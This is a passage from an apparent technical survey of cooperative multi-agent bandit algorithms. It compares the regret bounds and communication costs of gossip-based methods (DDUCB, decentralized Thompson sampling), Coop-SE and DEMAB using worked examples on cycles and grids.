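where w₀ = 1, w₁ = 1/(1 − ρ) and wᵣ₊₁ = 2wᵣ/(1 − ρ) − wᵣ₋₁. (The first round is an ordinary one, y₁ = P·y₀.) Each agent remembers its last two values and sends messages of the same size as before. The number of rounds now grows like 1/√ρ instead of 1/ρ.

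DDUCB requires every result's weight at every agent to be within one part in 22 of 1/N. For the cycle of 100 agents with weights 1/2 and 1/4, the formulas of Martínez-Rubio and colleagues prescribe 7,797 rounds of plain gossip to achieve this, but only 189 rounds of accelerated gossip. For rewards that follow no fixed distribution, *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) also uses accelerated gossip in blocks to reduce a network problem to a problem with delay.

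### The regret theorem

Let the gossip matrix have real eigenvalues and a positive spectral gap ρ, and let the rewards be subgaussian with parameter σ². For stages of

C = ln(44N) / √(2 ln(1/(1 − ρ))) rounds, rounded up,

Martínez-Rubio and colleagues prove that the group regret of DDUCB satisfies

R(T) < Σₖ 32(1 + 1/11)·σ² ln(NT)/Δₖ + (N(6C + 1) + 4)·Σₖ Δₖ,

where the first sum runs over the inferior arms. On a complete graph, one round of equal weighting mixes perfectly, so C is 1. The first term is the regret bound of a central UCB learner with a somewhat larger constant, and it contains nothing about the network. The second term does not depend on T. Up to constants it is (N ln N/√ρ)·Σₖ Δₖ when ρ is small.

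The proof counts the plays of one inferior arm k in three groups.

The first group is the plays made before there is enough evidence. After C rounds of mixing, all weights are nearly equal, so the agent's estimate is almost as precise as a plain average of the same results. The bonus then fails to cover the estimate's error with probability at most 1/s³. The number of results is random but can take at most s values, so summing over them gives a bound of 1/s². As long as the bonus covers the error, no agent chooses arm k once the ready results include more than 32(1 + 1/11)·σ² ln(NT)/Δₖ² plays of it.

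The second group consists of plays that the ready counters do not yet include. These plays come from at most 2C rounds, so N agents make at most 2NC of them.

The third group contains the cases where the bonus fails. Their expected number is at most 4NC + 4, nearly all from the first two stages, when s is still small. Adding N for the initial play by every agent brings the total bound to N(6C + 1) + 4.

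This proof handles random sample sizes better than the proof for the first version of coop-UCB, but it also has a gap. It treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on which agents played the arm and therefore on earlier rewards. A martingale argument like the one in the 2020 paper by Landgren and colleagues closes the gap without changing the constants.

When no gap exceeds 1, the theorem implies minimax regret of order √(KNTσ² ln(NT)) plus a term of order K·N ln N/√ρ. The first term exceeds the centralized benchmark only by a factor of order √ln(NT).

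In the instance-dependent theorem, the leading term matches that of the authors' lower bound up to a constant. The lower bound's additive term is only of order (N/K + 1)·Σₖ Δₖ, which is the regret from the first round, when agents have no information. The theorem's additive term is larger by a factor of up to min(K, N)·ln N/√(ln(1/(1 − ρ))), which is about 290 for two arms and 100 agents on the cycle. The lower bound does not depend on the network, because no agent has sent a message when the first round takes place, so it does not show how much of this factor is unavoidable.

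### A hundred agents on three networks

In the running example, the leading part of the theorem's bound is 32 × (12/11) × 0.25 × 16.12/0.1, or about 1,407, on every network. This is 17.5 times the central learner's 81. The excess comes from the wide bonus and the proof technique, not from gossip.

The additive part depends on the gossip weights through C. For the values below, every agent on the grid and the cycle keeps half the weight for itself and divides the rest equally among its neighbours (lazy weights). Opposite edges of the grid are joined, so every agent there has four neighbours. The spectral gap is then 0.048 for the grid and 0.00099 for the cycle. On the complete graph, each agent gives everyone the same weight. In an appendix, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues also give a sharper form of the additive term, which bounds the failures in the first two stages more tightly. The last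 column repeats the previous section's calculation for agents that forward every record.

| Network of 100 agents | Rounds per stage (C) | Leading part | Additive part | Additive part, sharper form | Whole bound with forwarded records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 1,407 | 70 | 35 | 101 |
| Wrapped grid, 10 by 10 | 27 | 1,407 | 1,630 | 685 | 191 |
| Cycle | 189 | 1,407 | 11,350 | 4,735 | 591 |

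The choice of weights makes a moderate difference. If each neighbour gets the weight 1/(δ + 1), where δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, then on the cycle C falls to 164 and the additive part falls to 9,850. With the same weights, an unwrapped grid needs stages of 43 rounds and has an additive part of 2,590.

On the cycle, the additive part is eight times the leading part. Making the game ten times as long raises the leading part by only 201, so the two become equal after about 3 × 10⁵⁴ rounds, or more than 10²¹ rounds in the sharper form. On the wrapped grid, they are equal after about 1.3 million rounds. DDUCB is asymptotically optimal up to a constant on all three networks, but on the cycle this applies only to games too long for anyone to play.

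The size of the gap Δ matters more than the length of the game. As Δ shrinks, the leading part grows like 1/Δ and the additive part falls in proportion to Δ. On the cycle, the two are equal at a gap of about 0.035. With a gap of 0.01, the leading part would be about 14,070 and the additive part only 1,135. Slow mixing therefore adds substantially to regret mainly when the arms are easy to tell apart, because each agent could have found the better arm in the time it spends waiting for the others.

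The theorem alone does not show that gossip on the cycle beats a well-tuned isolated learner at this horizon. With a gap of 0.1, it bounds the agents' regret at about 12,760, or 6,140 in the sharper form, while isolated agents with an optimal rule have a regret of about 5,760. The comparison is unfair to DDUCB because the last figure, from Lai–Robbins, has none of the slack in the theorem's constants. If isolated agents used a bonus as wide as DDUCB's, the same kind of proof would only bound their regret at about 92,000. Gossip therefore helps when the rule and the method of proof are alike.

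On the cycle, the bound for forwarded records allows for a delay of 50 rounds, the diameter, which gives an additive part of 500. The additive part of DDUCB's bound is 22.7 times as large. A factor of 3.8 comes from the length of a stage, which is 189 rounds rather than 50, and a factor of 6 comes from the proof, which allows for six stages of plays per arm.

On cycles and grids, 1/√ρ and the diameter increase at the same rate as the network grows. Accelerated gossip therefore takes only a factor of order ln N more rounds than forwarding, and its messages are far smaller. Gossip compares less well on a star, where 100 agents using weights of 1/(δ + 1) need stages of 60 rounds although the diameter is only 2. On expanders, where the spectral gap stays above a fixed value, C and each agent's share of the additive term grow only like ln N.

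### What the agents must know in advance

To run DDUCB, agents need N and a lower bound on the spectral gap, from which they compute C. They also need the gossip weights, which they can set if they know the largest number of neighbours any agent has. The theorem still holds if they overestimate C, but the additive term grows in proportion. For example, agents on a wrapped grid that assumed the spectral gap of a cycle would raise that term from 1,630 to 11,350.

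The agents can also estimate N by gossip. Each agent draws a random number, and all of them keep only the smallest, u. The agent that drew u enters it into a gossip process and the others enter 0, so every agent's value approaches u/N. Dividing u by this value gives an estimate of N. The algorithm can also run with only upper and lower bounds on N, using the upper bound to set C and the lower bound to set the bonus.

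Landgren and colleagues point out that agents can run coop-UCB2 without knowing the spectral gap. This is an advantage for agents that know nothing about their network, but coop-UCB2 has the far larger additive term in its regret bound.

### Simulations on cycles and grids

Martínez-Rubio and colleagues compared DDUCB with coop-UCB on cycles of 100 and 200 agents and on square grids of 100 and 225. Each of the 17 arms had Gaussian rewards with variance 1. One arm had a mean reward of 1, and the other sixteen had a mean of 0.8. They ran DDUCB with its recommended settings and let each agent use its own results immediately. For coop-UCB, they tried several values of γ and showed the best. They averaged ten runs of each algorithm.

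DDUCB's regret hardly rose after the first few stages. Coop-UCB had higher regret on all four networks, and its regret was still rising steeply after 10,000 rounds because the agents had not yet settled on the best arm. There were only ten runs, but the curves differ greatly in shape.

The experiment also indicates how loose the theorem's bound is. For the cycle of 100 agents, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 354,000, of which 315,000 is the additive part. Agents that chose at random would lose only about 188,000, so the bound does not show that DDUCB does better than random choice. Yet the simulated agents learned the best arm early. The large additive values for the cycle should therefore be read as upper limits on DDUCB's losses rather than estimates of them.

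### Sampling instead of bonuses

*Bayesian Algorithms for Decentralized Stochastic Bandits* (Lalitha and Goldsmith, 2020) combines gossip with Thompson sampling, a different rule for choosing arms. Under this rule, a single learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible average rewards of each arm. In every round it draws one value at random from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest value. An arm with little evidence has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw, so the learner explores without a bonus.

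In the decentralized version, an agent updates its distribution as if it had seen each of its own results N times, then averages the logarithms of its own and its neighbours' distributions. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, this is simple. Two numbers describe each distribution, essentially a count of successes and a count of failures, and the agents gossip about these counts. Multiplying each result by N makes up for the averaging, which reduces its weight to 1/N at every agent. There are no stages and no acceleration. (Running gossip also serves agents for whom the same arm has different average rewards, as in *Federated Bandit* (2020).)

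For 0-or-1 rewards, Lalitha and Goldsmith prove a bound on the average regret per agent. Multiplied by N, it limits the group regret to

(1 + ε)²·Σₖ Δₖ ln(NT)/d(μₖ, μ₁) + 3(1 + 8/ε)·(N ln N/ρ)·Σₖ Δₖ

plus a further term that does not depend on T. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of the two arms, and ε can be any positive number. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the leading term matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly in the limit. The factor c is therefore 1, compared with 17.5 in the theorem for DDUCB.

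The additive term is worse, because it contains 1/ρ instead of 1/√ρ and grows as ε shrinks. With ε = 1, two arms and a gap of 0.1, the term is about 1,240 for the complete graph of 100 agents and 1.26 million for the cycle with lazy weights. If all 100 agents played the worse arm in every round, their total regret after 100,000 rounds would be one million. Lalitha and Goldsmith acknowledge that their additive term is not tight and attribute this to the analysis, since the algorithm does much better in simulations.

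Decentralized Thompson sampling had lower regret than DDUCB and every version of coop-UCB in tests on a cycle and a grid of 100 agents. These tests used one Gaussian arm with mean 0.5 and sixteen with mean 0.1, and the results were averaged over 1,000 runs. In another test, with 20 agents on a cycle and 20 arms, the regret per agent was almost ten times lower. The algorithm's regret soon almost stopped rising, as DDUCB's did, but it levelled off earlier. The algorithm also needs less information, since the agents have to know N but not the spectral gap.

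On the grid, isolated agents using Thompson sampling had lower regret than agents that shared their results through coop-UCB. At these horizons, a wide bonus can thus waste more plays than communication saves. Sharing results still reduced regret when the rule for choosing arms was the same, since agents that combined Thompson sampling with gossip did better than the isolated agents in the same simulations.

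## Does every agent pay for a large network?

The gossip bounds of the previous section limit the total regret of the group. Dividing them by N bounds the average regret per agent, but the worst-placed agent may have far more regret than that. Sus-Act has a guarantee for every agent, but its additive term grows with the diameter D, so the guarantee can become weaker as agents join the network. Coop-SE, an algorithm by Barnea and colleagues, avoids both problems. Its bound holds for every agent, and its additive term does not depend on the size or shape of the network, apart from a logarithm of N.

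### One agent can bear nearly the whole loss

*Achieving Near-Optimal Individual Regret & Low Communications in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a swarm of drones, in which one drone that learns badly may crash into the others. It also describes DPE2, an algorithm in which a leader does all the exploring and the other agents play whatever arm it recommends. The group regret is of the best possible order, but it is concentrated on the leader, which loses about as much as it would alone, while the followers' losses do not grow with time.

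In the running example of 100 agents, two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the leader would lose about 58. The average loss per agent would be about 0.6, leaving aside the followers' fixed losses.

Wang and colleagues compared six algorithms in simulations with 25 agents on a complete network, 20 arms with average rewards taken from advertising data, and 30,000 rounds. DPE2 had the lowest group regret. A much simpler scheme, in which agents share every result immediately and each runs UCB on all the data, had the lowest individual regret. Choosing the algorithm with the lowest group regret would therefore not have minimized the regret of the worst-off agent.

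DDUCB has no leader, but its proof does not rule out a similar imbalance. The proof limits how often the whole network plays an inferior arm before there is enough evidence against it, so the group bound would still hold if one agent made nearly all of these plays.

An obvious remedy is to have all agents base their choices on the same data, as in Sus-Act and Wang and colleagues' UCB-TCOM, so that they share the regret equally. This has very little drawback on a complete network, but on a sparse one agents have to wait until the common data have reached everyone. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023) also obtains individual regret of the optimal order, but according to Barnea and colleagues its analysis covers only fully connected networks.

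### When more agents weaken the guarantee

Let L = Σₖ ln T/Δₖ, with the sum running over the inferior arms. Up to a constant, this is the regret of an isolated agent. Ideally, N agents that share their results would reduce it to L/N each. If they wait for the whole network, the bound becomes

L/N + D,

leaving out constants and factors that depend on K. On a cycle, D is N/2. The sum L/N + N/2 is smallest at N = √(2L), where it equals √(2L), and beyond that point each additional agent makes the bound worse. On a square grid, D is about 2√N and the smallest value is about 3·L^(1/3). No number of agents brings the bound below these values, and both go to infinity as the gaps shrink.

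Suppose there are five arms, four of them with a gap of 0.1, and a million rounds. Then L is about 553. The bound for a cycle reaches its minimum, about 33, with 33 agents. With 1,000 agents it is about 500, nearly all of it from waiting.

This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because it counts a full unit of regret for every round of waiting. Playing an arm with a gap of 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the regret, so the true loss from waiting is about a tenth as large. If there were only two arms and the agents knew the gap Δ, they could also split the cycle into groups of n neighbours and share results only within each group. Their regret would be of order ln T/(nΔ) + nΔ, and groups of about √(ln T)/Δ agents would reduce it to order √(ln T), whatever the gap.

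But agents do not know the gaps, and no single group size suits several arms with different gaps. An arm with a gap of 0.001 requires a very large group, but agents in a group that large would keep playing an arm with a gap of 0.5 long after nearby results had shown it to be poor.

### Using each record as it arrives

An agent that uses each record as soon as it arrives does not have to choose a group size. It can discard an obviously poor arm using records from its close neighbours, and decide between similar arms later, when records from more distant agents have arrived.

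A rough calculation for two arms on a very long line shows why distance then matters so little. After τ rounds, an agent has received τ − d records from each agent at distance d, which adds up to about τ² records over both directions. Telling the arms apart takes on the order of ln T/Δ² records, which arrive within about √(ln T)/Δ rounds. The agent loses at most Δ in each of these rounds, so its total loss is of order √(ln T). The gap Δ cancels because a smaller gap lengthens the wait but reduces the loss per round.

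On a cycle of 1,000 agents over a million rounds, an agent using Coop-SE's confidence intervals needs at most about 76 rounds to discard an arm with a gap of 0.5, and at most about 380 rounds for a gap of 0.1. In both cases its regret is at most about 19, and it discards the arm before any record from the far side of the cycle, 500 links away, could reach it.

A line is the worst case for this argument, because an agent in any connected network has at least about τ other agents within τ links, unless the network is smaller than that. On a grid or an expander, it has many more.

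### The algorithm and its bound

Coop-SE has the same confidence intervals, elimination rule and cyclic order of play as Sus-Act, but differs in two ways. First, each agent uses all the records it has received, including its own latest one, instead of waiting D rounds. Second, when an agent drops an arm, it reports this to its neighbours along with its new record. They drop the arm too and forward the report, as they do with records.

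Two agents may have different surviving arms for a while, because one has received a record or an elimination that the other has not. Agents do not need to know the network's diameter, only their own neighbours and the number N, which affects the width of the intervals.

Barnea and colleagues, who presented the result at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1 the regret of every agent is at most

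Σₖ 512 ln(3NTK)/(NΔₖ) + 64K·√ln(3NTK) + 16K² + 1.

Up to constants, and as long as N and K are at most powers of T, this is

L/N + K² + K√(ln T).

The minimax form is of order √(KT ln T/N) + K² + K√(ln T). If the number of agents is large enough for L/N to be negligible, the remainder does not depend on the gaps and grows very slowly with time. For example, √(ln T) is 3.7 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion.

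Barnea and colleagues describe this as the first individual bound without the diameter for rewards that follow fixed distributions. (For rewards without fixed distributions, Bar-On and Mansour (2019), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, had already proved one, but it depends on the agent's number of neighbours and grows like √T.)

On networks with a small diameter, a refined version of the bound is better. Its additive term is

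K · min{K + √(ln T), D}.

The algorithm is the same and the agents still do not need to know D. (The printed proof of this version works if D is at least about K. For smaller diameters it overlooks that a period it treats as long may be too short for every arm to get a turn. On such networks the additive term of Sus-Act, D ln K + K, is no larger up to constants.)

In another variant, each agent picks at random among the surviving arms in every round instead of taking them in turn. This changes the additive term to K ln T, which is smaller when the number of arms is much larger than ln T.

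### How neighbours stay in step

The proof is difficult because an agent gets most of its evidence from others. If its neighbours had already dropped an arm that it still plays, they would send it no new records about that arm, so the proof has to show that this disagreement cannot last.

Suppose that all confidence intervals contain the true averages. Then no agent ever drops the best arm, so agents can safely adopt each other's eliminations. Cases where an interval misses the true average are so rare that they add at most 1 to the regret.

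Now follow one agent, v, and divide its time into stages, each of which ends when v drops an arm. Let τⱼ be the length of stage j and sⱼ = K − j + 1 the number of arms that survive in it. Since v takes the arms in turn, it plays each about τⱼ/sⱼ times during the stage. An arm that v drops at the end of stage i therefore costs it about

Δ · (τ₁/s₁ + τ₂/s₂ + … + τᵢ/sᵢ).

The main lemma is that all agents within τⱼ/4 links of v have the same surviving arms as v throughout the second quarter of the stage. For example, if a stage runs from round 1,000 to round 1,400, the lemma applies to any agent u at most 100 links from v. By round 1,100, u has received all of v's earlier eliminations, so it no longer plays any arm that v has dropped. If u had dropped one of v's surviving arms before round 1,200, the news would have reached v by round 1,300. Then v would have dropped the arm too, and the stage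 would have ended before round 1,400. So the two agents have the same surviving arms from round 1,100 to round 1,200.

Agents thus synchronize without waiting for each other. In the second quarter of the stage, every agent within τⱼ/4 links of v plays each surviving arm about τⱼ/(4sⱼ) times, and the records of these plays all reach v before the stage ends. The network is connected, so at least min{τⱼ/4, N} agents are this close, counting v itself.

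It remains to compare this supply of records with the number that v needs. Write ℓ for ln(3NTK). As in the proof for Sus-Act, v has at most about 32ℓ/Δ² records of an arm with gap Δ while that arm survives. Allowing for rounding, the stages up to the one in which v drops the arm must satisfy

Σⱼ (τⱼ/sⱼ) · min{τⱼ/4, N} ≤ 256ℓ/Δ².

If a stage is long enough that τⱼ/4 exceeds N, the minimum is N, and the whole network contributes. Dividing by N shows that v plays the arm at most 256ℓ/(NΔ²) times in such stages. Multiplying this by Δ, and by 2 for rounding, gives the leading term of the bound.

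In shorter stages the minimum is τⱼ/4, so the inequality limits the sum of the squares, Στⱼ²/sⱼ, to 1,024ℓ/Δ². The regret depends on the sum of the τⱼ/sⱼ themselves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σⱼ τⱼ/sⱼ ≤ √(Σⱼ τⱼ²/sⱼ) · √(Σⱼ 1/sⱼ) ≤ (32√ℓ/Δ) · √(Σⱼ 1/sⱼ).

Multiplying by Δ removes the gap, as in the calculation for two arms on a line. The last square roots sum to at most K over all arms, and including the factor of 2 for rounding gives 64K√ℓ.

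The K² term comes from stages of at most 16sⱼ rounds. The second quarter of such a stage may be too short for an agent to try all its arms, so v may receive no records about some of those arms. There are at most K such stages, each lasts at most 16K rounds, and each round adds at most 1 to the regret, so together they add at most 16K².

This is also why random choice helps when there are many arms. An agent that picks at random plays any given arm with probability 1/sⱼ in each round, so even a short stage produces its share of records on average. Only stages of up to 16 rounds then need separate treatment. The drawback is that an agent may by chance play an inferior arm more often than expected, and allowing for this adds a term of order ln T for each arm.

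### What no algorithm can avoid

Barnea and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem and a network on which some agent has regret of order at least

√(KT/N) + √K.

The first term follows from earlier work by Ito and colleagues and applies even to a complete network. The second comes from a network shaped like a line.

Suppose that one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. There is no noise, so one result shows whether an arm is good, and the only problem is finding the good one. In τ rounds, an agent on the line receives at most τ(τ + 3) results, including its own. For more than 400 arms and τ = √K/20, this is at most K/100. Until the good arm is found, every result is 0 and gives no hint of where to look. If the good arm is placed at random, the probability is therefore at least 99 percent that the agent has not seen it after √K/20 rounds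 and has lost 1 in each of them. Since this probability is an average over all positions of the good arm, it must be at least 99 percent for at least one position.

With 10,000 arms, the agent receives at most 40 results in the first five rounds, so the argument shows a loss of about 5. The constant is far from tight. Even if the agents divided the arms among themselves perfectly, it would take about 100 rounds until an agent had results from all 10,000, and it would lose about 67 on average before it learned of the good one. On a grid, the number of results grows like τ³, and the same argument gives a lower bound of order K^(1/3). (Barnea and colleagues mention the weaker K^(1/4).)

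The theorem guarantees only that some agent incurs a loss. If there are at least as many agents as arms, an algorithm could permanently assign every arm to some agent, and an agent with the best arm would have no regret.

In the worst case over all gaps, the √K term matters only if there are more agents than rounds, because otherwise √(KT/N) is already at least √K. It also matters on easy problems like the one above, where L/N can be tiny. On such problems, an agent still has to wait for information about many arms to reach it, no matter how many other agents help.

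Barnea and colleagues describe their upper bound as almost matching the lower bound, which is fair for T and N but not for K. With 100 arms, the √K in the lower bound is 10, while the K² in the upper bound is 10,000. They leave open the correct dependence on K and whether the logarithmic factors are necessary.

### A cycle of 1,000 agents

The table compares the additive terms for a cycle of 1,000 agents and a million rounds, without constants and with gaps as large as 1. For DDUCB, each agent gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each neighbour, and ρ is the spectral gap for these weights. The figure for UCB-TCOM uses the bound that Barnea and colleagues attribute to it on general networks.

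| Algorithm | Additive term per agent | K = 5 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDUCB (average only) | K·ln N/√ln(1/(1 − ρ)) | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| UCB-TCOM | K·D | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Sus-Act | D ln K + K | 810 | 2,400 |
| Coop-SE, arms in turn | K² + K√(ln T) | 44 | 10,400 |
| Coop-SE, random choice | K ln T | 69 | 1,400 |

Barnea and colleagues give the DDUCB term on a cycle as K·N, which is 5,000 for five arms and 1,000 agents. The theorem by Martínez-Rubio and colleagues has an additional factor of ln N.

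For five arms, the term for Coop-SE is about 250 times smaller than the one for DDUCB. With 10,000 agents on the cycle, the terms for DDUCB, UCB-TCOM and Sus-Act would all be about ten times larger or more, while those for Coop-SE would stay the same. The dependence on the spectral gap therefore comes from averaging rather than from the network itself. DDUCB can use a result only after its weight is nearly the same at all 1,000 agents, which takes stages of about 2,400 rounds on this cycle. In Coop-SE, records keep their full weight when they are passed on, so an agent with records from 50 neighbours has an ordinary sample of known precision and can act on it.

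The price of Coop-SE is longer messages. Once records are arriving from the whole cycle, each agent receives about 1,000 new ones per round and has to pass them on, whereas a DDUCB message for five arms contains ten numbers. (Barnea and colleagues also have versions with short or infrequent messages whose bounds do not include the diameter.)

With 100 arms, Coop-SE has a larger additive term than Sus-Act when it plays arms in turn, because its term contains K². Choosing arms at random avoids most of this increase. Which algorithm has the best guarantee depends on whether the network is large compared with the number of arms.

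The constants also affect the comparison. For five arms with gaps of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the full Coop-SE bound on regret is about 2,430 per agent. The DDUCB theorem bounds the average regret at about 5,780, and its sharper form at about 2,010, slightly less than Coop-SE. DDUCB does better here than in the table because its additive term is proportional to the gaps. With gaps of 0.5, the Coop-SE bound falls to about 2,050 and the sharper DDUCB bound rises to about 10,000. In these guarantees, Coop-SE therefore has an advantage only when at least some arms are easy to rule out.

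At a gap of 0.1, an isolated agent with an optimal rule would have a regret of only about 276, to leading order. Even 1,000 agents are not enough to offset the constant of 512 in the Coop-SE bound. A fairer comparison is with an isolated agent that uses successive elimination with equally conservative confidence intervals, where the same kind of proof gives a bound of about 21,000. Barnea and colleagues report no simulations, so there is no evidence yet of how far below its bound Coop-SE's regret stays in practice.

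### UCB and Thompson sampling

The proof for Coop-SE depends on agents playing all surviving arms equally often, so two agents with the same surviving arms supply records at the same known rate even if their data differ. Under UCB, an agent's choice depends on the exact averages and counts of all arms, and it plays some arms very rarely. A few extra records can lead two neighbours to play different arms, which makes it hard to predict how much evidence about an inferior arm an agent will receive from its neighbours. Thompson sampling has the same problem. Barnea and colleagues point out that agents could synchronize by waiting for common data, as in UCB-TCOM, but this brings back the dependence on the network's diameter.

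No one has therefore proved that agents running UCB or Thompson sampling on whatever records they have can match Coop-SE's individual regret guarantee, though no known lower bound rules it out. This matters in practice because the regret of elimination has a much larger leading term than that of an optimal rule, as the comparison of Sus-Act with the queue construction showed. An individual regret bound for UCB that does not depend on the network's diameter might combine a small leading term with a small additive one.

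Existing individual bounds for UCB on sparse networks depend on the network. Barnea and colleagues cite work by Zhu and Liu on networks with one-way links, where the additive term is proportional to N. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (2026) also studies one-way links, but each agent can play only some of the arms. It compares each agent with the best arm available to that agent, since an agent without access to the best arm overall would otherwise have regret proportional to T. Its bound for a UCB method also has an additive term that depends on the network. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) cites the research on individual regret but studies agents that pursue their own interests. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a bound without the diameter for either UCB or Thompson sampling.

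## How few messages are enough?

On a cycle of 1,000 agents, Coop-SE requires each agent to pass on about 1,000 records per round, most of which are useless. In the running example (100 agents, two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds), a central learner rules out the worse arm after playing it about 806 times. Almost all of the agents' ten million results come from the better arm, long after the worse one has been ruled out.

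Papers on saving communication measure it in different ways, so a method can use little communication by one measure and a lot by another. Some papers count exchanges, which are moments when all agents may send messages of any length. (The literature calls these communication rounds, but here a round is always a round of play.) Others count the messages or numbers that the agents send over the whole game, or limit the bits in each message.

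### Finding the best arm against the clock

The trade-off is simplest in pure exploration, where the agents only have to name the best arm at the end, and playing a bad arm wastes nothing but time. With N agents, the speed-up is the number of plays a single learner needs divided by the number each agent needs, and it cannot be much more than N.

In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Karnin and colleagues (2013) studied what agents can achieve if they communicate only once, at the end. A plain majority vote gains nothing, because most agents would have to find the best arm on their own before voting. Instead, each agent draws a random subset of 6K/√N arms and spends half its time finding the best arm in the subset. It spends the other half playing that arm, then votes for it by sending its number and average reward. The agents discard every arm with at most √N votes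 and choose the remaining arm with the highest average reward.

Suppose there are 10,000 agents and 1,000 arms. Each agent tests 60 arms, so about 600 agents have the best arm in their subset. Some of these agents draw a subset that is too hard for the time available, but the proof shows that the best arm still gets at least 200 votes on average, and it needs more than 100. Together, the agents that voted for an arm have also played it many times, so its average is precise. The speed-up is about √N, or 100, up to logarithmic factors.

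No other method with a single final exchange can do much better. Hillel and colleagues show this with a problem in which two arms have average rewards of 1/2 + 1/√K and 1/2 − 1/√K, and the other K − 2 arms always give zero reward. A single learner needs on the order of K plays to find the two good arms and on the order of K more to compare them. If each of N agents makes cK/√N plays, for some small constant c, it finds the best arm with probability at most about c/√N and can then play it at most cK/√N times. All agents together therefore play the best arm at most about c²K times on average, which is too few for the comparison.

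With more exchanges, agents can eliminate arms together. In the multi-exchange algorithm of Hillel and colleagues, the agents sample all surviving arms equally and pool their averages. At the r-th exchange, they drop every arm whose average is more than 2⁻ʳ below the best. This gives the full speed-up of order N after at most 1 + log₂(1/Δ) exchanges, rounded up, where Δ is the smallest gap. A gap of 0.1 therefore requires at most five exchanges.

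They left open whether a second exchange could improve on √N. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019) showed in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* that it can for agents that know how much time they have. If exchanges divide the game into R stretches of independent play, the speed-up is N^((R−1)/R), again up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 agents, this is 100 with one exchange, 464 with two and 1,000 with three.

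Tao and colleagues also proved that a speed-up close to N requires at least on the order of ln N/ln ln N stretches, and gave an algorithm that needs about ln N. If the agents must instead reach a given level of certainty, however long it takes, the number of stretches has to grow almost as fast as ln(1/Δ), so the algorithm of Hillel and colleagues is close to the best possible. Knowing the deadline in advance therefore saves exchanges when the gap Δ is below 1/N.

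### Regret between exchanges

Regret adds a difficulty because agents that have not yet identified the best arm keep losing reward while they wait for the next exchange. Karpov and Zhang (2023) quantified this effect in *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits*.

Suppose the agents exchange results after t rounds, and next after x·t rounds. At the first exchange they have Nt results in total. Take two arms whose gap is slightly too small to detect with that many, so that 1/Δ² is about Nt. Until the next exchange an agent learns only from its own plays, and it would need about Nt more of them to tell the arms apart. If x is smaller than N, none of the agents can do this in time. Together they lose on the order of

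N · xt · Δ = x/Δ.

If x is larger than N, each agent finds the better arm on its own after about Nt rounds, and the loss is of order N/Δ, as it is without communication.

The total number of plays has to grow from 1 to NT over R stretches, so at least one stretch multiplies it by (NT)^(1/R) or more. For every algorithm there is consequently a problem on which the group regret is at least of order

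min{N, (NT)^(1/R)} / Δ,

divided by ln(NT)·ln ln(NT). The division allows for algorithms that choose the times of their exchanges in the light of earlier results.

In the running example NT is ten million. Leaving out the division, the minimum is 100 for up to three stretches, which means no improvement on isolation. It falls to 56 for four stretches, 10 for seven and 2 for 23. (These figures illustrate the scaling and are not a proven floor, since the division would make them about 45 times smaller here.)

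The matching algorithm uses successive elimination, and the total number of plays per surviving arm grows by a factor λ from one exchange to the next. Agents may play a bad arm up to λ times as often as necessary before they detect that it is bad, so the group regret is of order λ·Σₖ ln(NT)/Δₖ. With λ = 2, this is the same order as the central learner's regret. The number of stretches is at most log(NT)/log λ, or about 23 in the example. The agents stop communicating once a single arm is left, so with high probability they need only on the order of ln(1/Δ)/ln λ exchanges. For a given problem, this number need not grow with T.

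Karpov and Zhang also point out that N agents can run any batched algorithm by dividing the plays in each batch among themselves. The results of Perchet and colleagues on batches therefore carry over, and for two arms about ln ln(NT) exchanges suffice for near-optimal minimax regret. A multi-agent algorithm cannot always be converted into a batched one, because agents can react to their own results between exchanges, whereas a batched learner cannot react until the batch ends.

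### A handful of numbers per agent

An exchange may involve very long messages. In *Distributed Bandit Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) count the numbers sent rather than exchanges. Their agents communicate with a central server without delay. If every agent reported every result to all the others, they would send on the order of N²T numbers, or a billion in the running example. The algorithm DEMAB sends only on the order of N·ln(NK) numbers on average, regardless of T. Its group regret is of order √(NKT ln T), which is within a factor √(ln T) of the minimax benchmark.

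DEMAB starts with T/(NK) rounds in which each agent eliminates arms independently. This adds only about √(NT) to the group's regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the period is short. The agents then merge their work in phases. While there are more surviving arms than agents, each agent is responsible for some of those arms. It sends the server only the highest average among them, and the server announces the highest average overall. Each agent then drops any of its arms that are clearly worse. Once the surviving arms number no more than the agents, the server assigns several agents to each arm and collects their averages.

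The communication cost does not grow with T because the agents start by playing alone for a fixed fraction of the game. The later phases quadruple in length, so only about 4 + 1.5 ln(NK) of them fit into the rest. If the arms were divided unevenly, an agent with few arms would have to wait for an agent with many, and would play its own arms too often in the meantime. To avoid this, the agents use shared random numbers to divide the arms at random, and the server redistributes arms if the shares become too unequal.

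Cooperation gains nearly all its possible benefit when agents send N·ln(NK) numbers in total, which is close to the fewest possible. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that if agents send fewer than N/3,000 numbers in total on average, then on some problem their group regret is of order N√(KT), the same as without communication. Most agents would then send and receive nothing, so they could hardly do better than learning alone.

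For instance-dependent regret, DEMAB's agents skip the initial stage of playing alone. Communication then rises to order N ln T, and regret has the same order as the central learner's, but with large constants. With the paper's phase lengths, the worse arm in the running example would last four phases and be played about 366,000 times, for a regret of about 36,600. Isolated agents using an optimal rule would have a regret of only 5,760. A central learner following the same phases would have the same regret as DEMAB, so the excess comes from the conservative phases, not from the lack of messages.

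### Silence about the best arm

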